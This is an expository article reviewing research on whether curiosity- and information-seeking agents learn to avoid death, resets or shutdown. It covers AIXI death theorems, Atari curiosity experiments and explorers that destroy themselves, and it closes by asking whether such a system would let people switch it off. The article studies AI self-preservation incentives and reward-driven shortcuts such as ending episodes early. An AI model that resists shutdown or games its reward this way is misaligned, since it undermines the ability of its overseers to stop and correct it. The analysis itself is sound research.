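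These conclusions have different levels of support. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The match between reward seeker and survival agent follows in a few lines from the conditions of the special case. The claim that the knowledge seeker is more than a survival agent rests on the simpler related agent. Ring and Orseau give only the one-sentence reason for their remark that the knowledge seeker tries to survive, and they don't specify how much knowledge it would give up for safety. That reason also depends on which program replaces the original code. The original code evaluates future histories by its own utility, whichever program produces them, so it would lose no utility if the replacement explored equally well.

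### Death as the end of all percepts

Martin and colleagues define death differently, using the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts. These may add up to less than one because some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, for example, they interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further percepts and takes no further actions.

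Their Theorem 5 proves that, for an agent maximising expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is zero. The proof adds a "death percept" to the environment, which has the missing probability and repeats forever once it appears. Every term after death then contributes zero to the total, so each policy has the same value as before. The agent therefore plans as if death were worth zero, without its designers having to give it any concept of death.

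The choice of zero for rewards then affects which policy is best. In a world without death, adding the same number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of how death changes this. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the agent dies before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

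Martin and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases, both for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as some action has nonzero value (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). They tentatively suggest using the second result as a "tripwire", so that an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could threaten people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

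### Where information falls relative to zero

Martin and colleagues write about rewards and do not discuss information gain, so applying their theorem to a knowledge seeker extends their result. Theorem 7 concerns an agent that knows its environment and so has nothing to learn about it. For a knowledge seeker, the agent's own beliefs must therefore replace the true environment. The proof still works after this change, with "certain death" meaning death that the agent considers certain.

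Expected information gain is never negative, so the information seeker avoids certain death as long as it has anything left to learn. This result agrees with the formula for campaigns.

Penalizing surprise has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent's reward for each percept is log₂ ξ(e), which is zero if it was sure of the percept and negative otherwise. A future with ten unpredictable coin flips is worth −10, and death is worth 0. The agent never gains by surviving, and it loses if it would receive any percept it wasn't sure of.

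Similar objectives can have utilities of opposite sign. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists two versions of the agent that seeks unlikely percepts, one with utility −log ξ and the other with −ξ. Both prefer less probable histories, but the first utility is never negative and the second is never positive, so under this definition of death only the first gives the agent a reason to survive.

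Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker has a utility of the second kind. It is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the environments that the agent's history has not ruled out. Suppose the agent would reduce this weight to 1/8 if it survived, while a replacement program would leave it at 1/2. If death ends all percepts before the set time, no utility ever arrives, so the total is zero. Adding 1 to the utility changes which outcome is best:

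| Outcome | Utility −ρ(h) | Utility 1 − ρ(h) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent survives and learns | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| Other code replaces it, and percepts continue | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| All percepts end | 0 | 0 |

With the original utility, the agent prefers survival to replacement, as Ring and Orseau claim, but it would prefer the end of all percepts to either. Their conclusion that it tries to survive therefore depends on their definition of death as replacement. With the shifted utility, it prefers survival whether death is defined as replacement or as the end of all percepts.

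How the agent measures information also matters when it may die before seeing a result. It could measure the drop in entropy or how far its beliefs move (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), but these lead to the same plans only if every possible result reaches the agent. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a test kills nine times in ten and a 10% chance that it is harmless. Dying would settle the question, but the agent would never see that result. Surviving would leave it less certain than before, at close to 50:50. Counting only what the agent learns if it survives gives an expected entropy drop of −0.10 bits, which is worse than the zero from certain death, and an expected divergence of +0.16 bits. Of the two measures, only the divergence is never negative in expectation when the agent may not live to see the result.

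### Survivors that stop expecting to die

An agent's incentive to avoid death depends on how likely it thinks death is, but it can never observe its own death. For every risky environment, there is a safe one that produces the same percepts with the same relative probabilities but never ends. Martin and colleagues show that an agent using Bayes's rule never shifts its belief from the safe environment towards the risky one (Theorem 10). Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe environment gains weight relative to the risky one. Only the agent's death could reverse this, and it learns nothing after dying. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, falls towards zero in the long run, whatever the true risk (Theorem 11).

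For example, suppose every step carries a true 10% risk of death, and the agent starts out assigning 99% probability to this environment and 1% to its safe twin. Its first estimate of the risk is 9.9%. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 44 steps the two environments are about equally likely, and the estimate is roughly 5%. After 100 steps it is 0.026%, while the true risk is still 10%. Only about one agent in a hundred would survive the first 44 steps, so very few ever become this confident. Those few reason correctly, because surviving is evidence of safety, but their estimates are too low because they were lucky.

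Theorem 10 concerns only beliefs, so it also applies to an information seeker that starts with the same hypotheses. If the seeker has 2 bits left to learn, a true 10% risk of death reduces the information it can expect to gain by 0.2 bits. The agent that has survived 100 steps estimates this loss at about 0.0005 bits, so it would take the risk for almost any gain in information. It has lost most of its reason to avoid that kind of shutdown and most of its caution about accidents.

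This does not extend to risks that the agent has never taken. Martin and colleagues describe an environment where one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so its experience fits this environment and an otherwise identical one where jumping is safe equally well, and it continues to believe that a jump might kill it. A long-lived agent may therefore ignore a danger it has met every day and still avoid a new one. Reading that people have switched off other systems can make the agent take seriously the hypothesis that a certain switch is fatal. But the records cannot favour that hypothesis over an otherwise identical one in which the switch is safe, because both predict the same records.

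### Is the missing probability really death?

In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter call death the "mainstream" reading of the missing probability, but they know of no strong arguments that this probability tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops making predictions may be a poor model of a world that continues. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. One way to plan under such ignorance is to assume the worst continuation the agent's model allows.

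If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so both readings give the same values. The values differ when zero is not a possible reward. In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 instead of 2/3 and beats the safe one. With negative rewards, the worst continuation is the lowest reward forever, so the agent has no reason to seek it. The death-seeking behaviour in Theorem 8 therefore depends on reading the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst continuation.

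If an agent measures information by how much its beliefs change, its worst continuation is one that teaches it nothing. That continuation and death are both worth zero, so both readings give the agent the same reason to avoid the missing probability. The argument about campaigns does not depend on either reading, because a system can model a shutdown as an ordinary event with its own probability.

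## Did curious game-playing agents learn to avoid "game over" without any score?

Some curious agents appeared to learn to avoid "game over" without any score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), still the main source for this finding, Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained game-playing agents on curiosity alone and noticed that they avoided dying. Dying would have sent the agents back to an opening they already knew, which plausibly explains the behavior, but the study measured scores much more thoroughly than survival. Later experiments that counted deaths and falls found that similar agents did badly in some games.

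### A reward for wrong predictions

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had introduced the method a year earlier. The agent includes a model that predicts what the game will look like after each action. The worse the prediction, the larger the reward:

reward = ‖ f(x, a) − φ(x′) ‖²

Here x is the agent's current view of the game (its last four frames), a is its action, and x′ is the view that follows. The function φ turns a view into a list of 512 numbers, called features, and f is the model's prediction of the features of x′. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. The model keeps learning as the agent plays, so its errors on familiar screens shrink, and so does the reward for returning to them.

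The results depend on which features the model predicts. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every game where Burda and colleagues compared the options, while random features and inverse-dynamics features both did well. Random features come from a neural network whose weights are set at random and never change. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that is trained to identify which action the agent took between two successive views, so they mostly describe things the agent can influence.

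The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games (old home video games that researchers use as standard tests), *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. In the experiments on curiosity alone, the researchers used the game score only to judge the results, not to train the agents. They usually ran 128 copies of a game at once and averaged the results of three training runs.

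### Why the researchers hid the end of the game

After each action, a game normally gives a learning program the next observation, a reward, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. In this study, the game gave only the observation, as OpenAI explained in a 2018 article about the work.

The end-of-episode signal makes the learning algorithm stop adding up future rewards at that point, so death is worth zero, as it is for AIXI. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent trained with this signal could get a high score in Breakout from a constant reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. With a constant negative reward, it would try to end the game as quickly as possible. A curious agent's reward, squared prediction error, is never negative, so the signal would have given the agent a reason to survive even if the rest of the game taught it nothing new.

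Without the signal, the total of future rewards carries on into the next game. This is a non-episodic return, while a total that stops at death is an episodic return. If V is the total discounted reward that the agent expects from a given position, then

cost of dying, episodic = V(current position)

cost of dying, non-episodic = V(current position) − V(opening)

Suppose every new screen gives a reward of 1 and every familiar one 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99, and an agent that stays alive keeps finding new screens. Staying alive is then worth 100. An agent that dies has to cross familiar screens before it reaches new ones again, and the cost depends on how many there are:

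| Familiar screens between the opening and the first new one | Cost of dying, episodic | Cost of dying, non-episodic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 57 |
| 500 | 100 | 89 |

Dying can also leave the agent better off. If it is stuck among familiar screens, its position is worth only 10, while returning to the start of the game, ten steps from something new, is worth 91. Burda and colleagues accept this, describing death as an event "to be avoided only if it is boring".

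They add that earlier experiments without a score had neglected the issue. This matters for the 2017 result, in which an agent trained only on curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because an agent killed early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops being surprising. But if the agent's total reward also stopped growing when it died, it had a second reason to dodge, and we can't separate the two explanations using this result.

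### How it works in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A brick disappears when the ball hits it, which leaves a pattern that the agent has seen less often and the model predicts less well, so the reward rises. OpenAI reports spikes in reward early in training when a new arrangement of bricks appeared, and another when the agent first cleared the level after several hours.

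The longer the ball stays in play, the more complicated the pattern of remaining bricks becomes. If the agent misses the ball too often, it runs out of lives and the full wall returns. Every earlier game began with that wall, so the model predicts it well and the reward is low.

The learning algorithm makes actions more likely when high rewards tend to follow them. Returning the ball leads to unfamiliar patterns, while missing it eventually leads back to the full wall, so the agent learns to return the ball. Its score rises as a by-product, because each brick is worth points. The agent only needs to estimate that the screens after a reset will bring less reward than the ones it would otherwise reach, which doesn't require any concept of death.

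### Scores, levels and rallies

Curious agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 36 of the 48 Atari games (75%), and those with random features did so in 70%. The appendix gives lower figures, about 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. In some games, curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself, but in others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play.

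A high score can have little to do with survival or skill for its own sake. In Bowling, the curious agent beat agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. According to OpenAI, it learned to bowl strikes because the scoreboard flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, new areas are hard to predict, so curiosity rewards moving forward through the game. Burda and colleagues trained their agent for about a hundred times as long as the 2017 agent, and it passed several levels. When they increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Getting that far requires avoiding many fatal hazards, but these results measure the agent's progress, not how often it died.

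*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the basic Mario result. It rebuilt eight intrinsic-reward methods and matched the original figure of 30% for the 2017 method. It also reports agents that solved several levels without the game's rewards. Like the earlier work, it measured success in the game.

Pong provides the most direct evidence about how long the agents kept playing. In the two-player version, one agent controlled both paddles, which made the score meaningless, so the researchers recorded the length of each episode instead. Rallies grew longer over training until they reached a limit of the emulator, the program that imitates the old console. The emulator then began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions. This malfunction, rather than better play, caused the sudden jump in episode length at that point.

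OpenAI reports that when the agent played Pong against the game's built-in opponent, it tried to prolong the game instead of winning. The study's appendix supports this, showing that episodes kept getting longer after the score had levelled off. This result is more informative than the Breakout one because winning at Pong ends the game, and an agent that aimed for a high score would have no reason to put off winning.

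### Avoiding death or looking for new screens?

The study's main claim about survival is an observation: "In practice, we do find that the agent avoids dying in the games". The main text gives no count of deaths to support it. The closest data to a measure of survival are in the appendix, which plots mean episode length for eight Atari games and Mario but discusses only the Pong result.

Episode length is also an imperfect measure, because a game may last longer if the agent avoids danger, moves slowly, or reaches a part that takes longer to play. In Breakout, score and survival rise together, so an increase in either doesn't show which one the agent's reward favours.

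The agent may also stay alive for a simpler reason than avoiding the reset. Hitting bricks produces new patterns and requires keeping the ball in play, so an agent trained to maximize only the reward from the next few hits would stay alive longer, even if it gave no weight to what happens after death. Long rallies in Pong also fit both explanations, since the agent may be prolonging the rally for the reward from events within it.

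The two explanations predict different behaviour if dying no longer returns an agent to the start of the game. Researchers could train one group of agents in the usual game and send another group to an unfamiliar level after each death. If the boring opening deters agents from dying, the second group should take more risks and might even seek death. If the second group plays just as carefully, the rewards available during play are enough to explain its survival. Burda and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their account of Breakout is a good explanation of what the reward favours, but there is limited evidence that the return to a boring opening caused the agents to avoid dying.

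### From prediction error to information gain

The reward in these experiments also differs from the information gain in a campaign. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that if events in a game are random, the agent is still rewarded for watching them even when its model is perfect. In this respect, their agent is more like the entropy-seeking agent than the information-seeking one.

Most Atari games contain little randomness, so the two measures may still favour similar behaviour there. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested this by training agents on 100 million frames of each of three Atari games and then calculating how much the agents had learned. The researchers shrank each screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, then estimated how much each agent's experience reduced uncertainty about which screen follows each action.

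In Breakout, an agent trained only on the 2017 curiosity reward scored 0.346 on this measure of information gain, compared with 0.020 for a random player and 0.277 for an agent trained on the game score. The curious agent also earned about ten times as many points per step as the random player, which supports the earlier Breakout result. Its lead over the random player in information gain was smaller in Seaquest, a submarine game (0.370 against 0.221), and in Montezuma's Revenge (0.017 against 0.012), where it earned almost no points.

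So in these games, rewarding prediction error did lead agents to gather information. However, Matusch and colleagues counted each transition between screens only once, reasoning that seeing it again teaches nothing in a nearly deterministic game. Their measure is therefore close to a count of the different transitions an agent has seen, and we would expect a novelty-seeking agent to score well on that.

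The 2017 study also shows what can happen when the curiosity reward runs out. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Mario's first level and then tested it on the third, where it covered an average distance of 319. After further training there on curiosity alone, its average fell to 98. The agent had reached a point it could not get past, and everything before that point was already familiar, so it received almost no reward and its play slowly deteriorated. This fits the argument that the incentive to continue depends on having something left to learn, although the agent lost its general ability to play and not just its caution.

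### A reset is not a shutdown

In a reset, the agent loses only its place in the game, while a shutdown would take away all its future rewards. An episodic return therefore models a shutdown more closely than the return Burda and colleagues used. They removed the end-of-episode signal, which made their test of curiosity cleaner but less like the case of a system that people switch off.

The agent also dies many times during training and sees what follows each time, which it could not do with a permanent shutdown. Designers could instead train many copies, stop some of them and have the learning algorithm count no reward after a stop, but that would reintroduce the signal that Burda and colleagues removed.

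The general principle from the games is that an agent can learn to avoid an event because it reduces future intrinsic reward, even without any reward for survival itself. The experiments do not show that such an agent would recognise a shutdown in advance. They also do not show that it would interfere with anyone trying to shut it down, since none of the games included a person for it to interact with.

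### Later experiments that counted deaths

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) measured survival directly, comparing agents that seek surprise, including some trained with the 2017 curiosity method, with agents that avoid it. They counted deaths in Tetris, damage from fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, and falls in simulated robot tasks. They trained each type of agent six times in the games and twelve times in the robot tasks.

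The surprise-avoiding agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, with no deaths by the end of training. The curious agents got worse, because they built new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows. They also got worse at Doom, and in the robot tasks they jumped off a cliff and a pedestal. Their reward favors unfamiliar results, even those that soon end the episode.

According to Berseth and colleagues, Tetris differs from most Atari games in where novelty comes from. In many Atari games, little changes unless the agent plays well, so looking for new screens encourages skill. In Tetris, new blocks keep arriving whatever the agent does, and playing badly fills the board with unfamiliar patterns. Whether curiosity helps an agent survive therefore depends on the game, and results from Breakout and Mario do not show that curious agents survive in general.

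Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in Tetris games limited to 200 steps. Agents that only sought surprise did not consistently survive to the limit, while agents that minimised surprise did, as did agents trained on the game's own reward and agents that learned whether to seek or avoid surprise.

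Unlike in the 2018 study, Hugessen and colleagues measured surprise only against what the agent had seen in the current episode. They cleared that record at the start of each new episode, so earlier games never made the opening boring. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tests based on Game Boy games, also clears its record of past frames at the start of each episode. It uses curiosity to search for interesting stretches of play, and notes that these games are too complex to finish on curiosity alone.

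Clearing the agent's record of what it has seen after each game can reverse its incentive to avoid dying, if rewards earned after death still count toward its total. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it sees each of 20 screens in a game, and nothing for seeing them again. Once it has seen all 20, it earns nothing more by staying alive, but it can earn up to 20 more in a new game. The argument that death is boring therefore works only if the agent's record lasts from one game to the next.

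### What recent survival games measure

Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft, comes close to providing the comparison that the 2018 study lacked, because death does not return players to a familiar map. Players have to find food and water, build tools and fight enemies. When they die, they lose everything they have collected and start again in a new, randomly generated world.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared adults, children and agents in this game, with thirteen training runs for each type of agent. Adults explored better than the agents that had only intrinsic rewards. An agent with a reward designed for the game also explored better than these intrinsically rewarded agents on most measures. Its reward included a small bonus for regaining health and a penalty for losing it. But all five exploration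 scores measure achievements or how much of the map players visited, so they do not show whether the curious agents learned to live longer.

One player remarked, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die", which complicates the idea that death is boring. The first death in a game is informative, and death becomes predictable only after a player has seen what follows.

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained agents without any task reward in Craftax-Classic, another survival game of this kind. Their reward instead favours situations whose future is hard to predict, and their agents unlocked more achievements than agents using the 2017 method. Some achievements take many steps, so this suggests that the agents survived long enough to complete them. The evidence is indirect, because an agent could also unlock more achievements by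 working faster without living longer.

Dying often gives an agent no direct feedback, so *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) adds an intrinsic reward modelled on fear, which discourages the agent from approaching states that end the episode. In a simulated walk along a pavement, the agent learned to avoid those states. The fear reward was designed to make the agent cautious, whereas the Breakout agent learned only from its prediction errors.

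## When does curiosity lead an agent towards danger instead of away from it?

In the 54 environments that Burda and colleagues studied, dying usually returned curious agents to screens they already knew, which gave them a reason to stay alive. But curiosity can also encourage risk-taking, because dangerous places are often unfamiliar and a restart may set the agent back only a little. The best evidence comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles.

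### A prediction task with a fixed answer

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a new curiosity reward that uses two neural networks. The target network turns each screen into fixed random features, like those in the study of 54 environments. The predictor network learns to copy them, training on the screens that the agent visits. The reward is the copying error:

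reward = ‖ f̂(x′) − f(x′) ‖²

Here x′ is the new screen, f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor. The predictor matches the target's output well on screens similar to those it has trained on and badly on others, so the error measures how unfamiliar a screen is. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros and varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

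An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen can get stuck watching random noise, but here every screen has one correct answer that the predictor can learn.

### "Game over" as an ending or as a restart

The researchers trained some agents on this reward alone, without the game score, and compared episodic with non-episodic returns. The game restarts after "game over" in both cases, so the agents differ only in how they add up their rewards.

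This makes it the closest experimental comparison of true termination, after which nothing counts, and a reset, after which the agent only has to replay familiar rooms.

Burda and colleagues argue that an episodic return can make an agent too cautious. They imagine a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. Suppose that staying in the part of the game she knows is worth 40 units of future curiosity reward, the secret room would add 30, and starting again is worth 35. If she fails, the game is over. With a probability p of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

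episodic: 70p > 40, so p > 57%

non-episodic: 70p + 35(1 − p) > 40, so p > 14%

The experiment fits this argument. Non-episodic agents found more rooms and scored more points, although the points played no part in their training. They found the most rooms with a discount factor of 0.999, which gives more weight to distant rewards than 0.99 does. One run with that setting found 21 rooms.

The paper reports rooms and scores, not death rates, so the claim that episodic agents were too cautious is an interpretation. The level's layout suggests another possible explanation. It has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. An agent that has spent its keys on the wrong doors may need to restart before it can reach other rooms, and only the non-episodic return counts what it finds after the restart. The non-episodic agents may therefore have found more rooms because they had less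 reason to avoid restarting, without taking more risks at each obstacle. Counting deaths at the same obstacles would help separate the two explanations.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity and the game score together. Agents with non-episodic curiosity again found more rooms, but the difference was smaller and average scores were similar. The researchers think the game score helped preserve useful behaviour.

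The researchers kept the return for the score itself episodic, because otherwise an agent could collect some points near the start, get itself killed and repeat the cycle forever. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* mentions a bug that made this return non-episodic. They discovered it only because the agent's estimate of its future score looked suspiciously periodic.

### Jumping over skulls

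Burda and colleagues noticed that agents rewarded for both score and curiosity often stayed close to danger after collecting all the points they could reliably get. These agents kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls", and they saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!

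"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tentatively suggests that dangerous situations attract a curious agent because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones. An older kind of curiosity bonus, which gives a reward of 1/√n for a situation the agent has visited n times, shows how this could work. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a safe ledge that the agent has visited 10,000 times would give a reward of 0.01, while a jump over a deadly skull that it has made 100 times would give 0.1. If the agent would lose 5 units of future reward by dying, the extra 0.09 makes the jump worthwhile as long as the chance of dying is below 1.8%. After 2,500 jumps, the reward is only 0.02 and the acceptable risk falls to 0.2%, so the attraction should fade with practice.

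The way the two returns combine may also have encouraged this behaviour. The score return stopped at "game over", but the agent expected few further points, and the curiosity return carried on into the next game. Neither return therefore gave the agent a strong reason to avoid the skull. This explanation follows from the agent's design, but the researchers did not test it.

The agent could receive a curiosity reward for losing a life. In a recording of one game, the researchers labelled the moments when this reward rose sharply. Four spikes coincided with losing a life and eight with a narrow escape from an enemy. The largest spike came when the agent picked up a torch for the first time. The smaller spikes came with fairly rare events that it had already experienced several times.

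These spikes do not show that the agent tried to lose lives. Losing a life did not end the episode, so the agent could keep playing and collect the reward for the unfamiliar screens that followed. It also needed skill to jump over a skull repeatedly without touching it. An agent can therefore seek out dangerous situations while avoiding death. The researchers did not report how often the agent died while jumping over skulls.

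### Explorers that have to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) also gives a theoretical argument that sufficiently thorough explorers will destroy themselves. It considers reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that they eventually do as well as their position allows. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever.

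Suppose such an agent stops trying a plan, like jumping from a great height. In another possible environment, which matches everything the agent has seen so far, one more attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart without making that attempt. Since its guarantee covers both, it can never permanently give up on the plan.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent must therefore carry out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. The agent will eventually be destroyed unless the opportunities for it stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that no longer has such opportunities "incapacitated", because an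 advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it became unable to destroy itself.

One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. The theorem applies to agents that must settle such questions to meet their guarantee.

This argument does not apply to every curious agent. AIXI, for example, can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and an uncertain one, which gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875.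 But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date will ever come falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops exploring.

A system with a campaign-level objective makes the same kind of comparison, but weighs information instead of reward. The theorem does not directly cover such a system, because the system has no guarantee about rewards from the environment. However, the theorem covers BayesExp and Inq, two agents that explore in bursts and act like a knowledge-seeking agent during those bursts.

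Cohen and colleagues tested both in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Over 20 simulations, these agents explored until they fell into traps. They planned only six steps ahead, so their calculations could include very little of the information they would lose by being trapped permanently. Longer planning might have made them more careful.

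A third agent, Mentee, asked a mentor for help. The more it expected to learn from exploring, the more likely it was to let the mentor choose the action. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the other agents and the mentor itself. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) similarly proposes that agents ask for help in unfamiliar situations instead of experimenting.

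### Information gain near lava

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) counted how often agents with different intrinsic rewards died over five runs of 10,000 steps. Their grid contained lava, which killed the agent and ended the episode, and ice, which made the results of its moves unpredictable.

The agent that sought only information gain discovered more of the grid than any other agent, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slipped into the lava. This happened partly because its estimate of information gain was flawed and did not account for the ice staying unpredictable however much experience the agent had. An ideal information seeker would stop seeking out the ice once it knew the odds of slipping. The result still matters for practical systems, which also have to estimate information gain.

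Another agent sought empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. It never died, because it stayed where it started. An agent that received the sum of the curiosity and empowerment rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more for each death.

Seeking control can also prevent an agent from learning something important. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring. Inspecting it permanently turns off a display that responds to the machine's buttons. They prove that an agent maximising its average empowerment always skips the inspection, because it would lose control of the display.

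### Agents that avoid surprise

The surprise-avoiding agents that Berseth and colleagues trained also survived well in Tetris, Doom and some of the robot tasks. Their reward is log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the current situation under a model fitted to what the agent has seen so far in the episode. This reward is higher in familiar situations, so it is roughly the opposite of the curiosity reward.

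Berseth and colleagues also measured how much novelty arises in several games when the agent doesn't seek it, by comparing the entropy of the situations different agents encountered. In Tetris, random play gave an entropy of 17.1, close to the 18.6 of a curious agent trained with the random-network reward, while the surprise-avoiding agent reduced it to 5.2. In Gravitar, an Atari game where an agent has to look for novelty, random play gave 167.8 and the curious agent reached 198.6.

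However, avoiding surprise did not always keep agents playing. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting position. In Tetris, they could finish quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower, which also kept the board predictable. To prevent this, the researchers had to make the Doom player invulnerable during training and let Tetris episodes continue after a failed game. A failed Tetris game then emptied the board but did not clear the agent's record of what it had seen.

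The reward's sign may explain part of this behaviour. In Tetris, log p(s) is never above zero, so if rewards stop accumulating when an episode ends, ending it early avoids further negative rewards. Martin and colleagues proved the same effect for idealised agents. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* found it with an earlier version of its fear reward, which was intended to make the agent careful but was slightly negative at every step. That version cut the average episode from 115 steps to 61, because the best policy was now to end the walk early by seeking the event the agent was supposed to avoid.

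The success in Tetris and Doom therefore shows that surprise-avoiding agents can learn to prevent accidents when ending the episode is no longer an option, but not that they would choose to continue if they could stop. The robot results depend less on this change. In a separate test with fixed-length episodes, the agents still learned to fall less often from the cliff and the pedestal.

Seeking and avoiding surprise can also work together. In a maze with enemies, a surprise-avoiding agent did not explore enough to find the safe room until the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. It then experienced more surprise early on, while looking for the doors, but much less later. Hugessen and colleagues trained an agent to choose between seeking and avoiding surprise. It favours whichever objective lets it change its level of surprise the most, compared with an agent acting at random.

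### Comparing what lies on each side of the event

To predict whether curiosity favours a risk, we need to compare what the agent expects to learn if the dangerous event happens with what it expects to learn otherwise. The event itself may also teach it something. If q is the chance of the event, the agent does better by taking the risk when

extra learning from the risky action > q × (learning if the event does not happen − learning from the event − learning after it)

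For Alice, the extra learning is 30p and the chance of "game over" is 1 − p. With a non-episodic return, the bracket is 40 − 0 − 35 = 5. With an episodic return, it is 40, because nothing after the event counts. If the bracket is negative, the agent has a reason to cause the event even when it learns nothing from the action that leads to the event.

The agent estimates all these quantities itself, in the units of its reward. For an agent with the random-network reward, "learning" means seeing unfamiliar screens, whether or not it gets any useful information from them. The event itself adds to the agent's total only if the agent observes the result, so losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge can add to it, but a permanent shutdown with no further observations cannot.

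Whether curiosity leads an agent towards danger also depends on what its model predicts after death. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) discusses agents that try to keep as wide a variety of actions and situations available as possible. These agents normally stay alive because their models treat death as a state in which they can do nothing more. The paper points out that death increases physical disorder, so a model that counted this disorder as variety would make death attractive unless the agent distinguished itself from its surroundings.

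In a laboratory, the rule can favour an interruption over continuing. Suppose a system expects to learn 2 bits if its campaign continues. If people stop it for repairs, it expects to learn 0.3 bits from a fault report when they restart it, and then another 1.8 bits with the repaired instrument. Without discounting, the interruption is worth 2.1 bits, slightly more than continuing. If the system expects the shutdown to be permanent, it expects to lose all 2 bits.

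## Would a system that values information let people switch it off?

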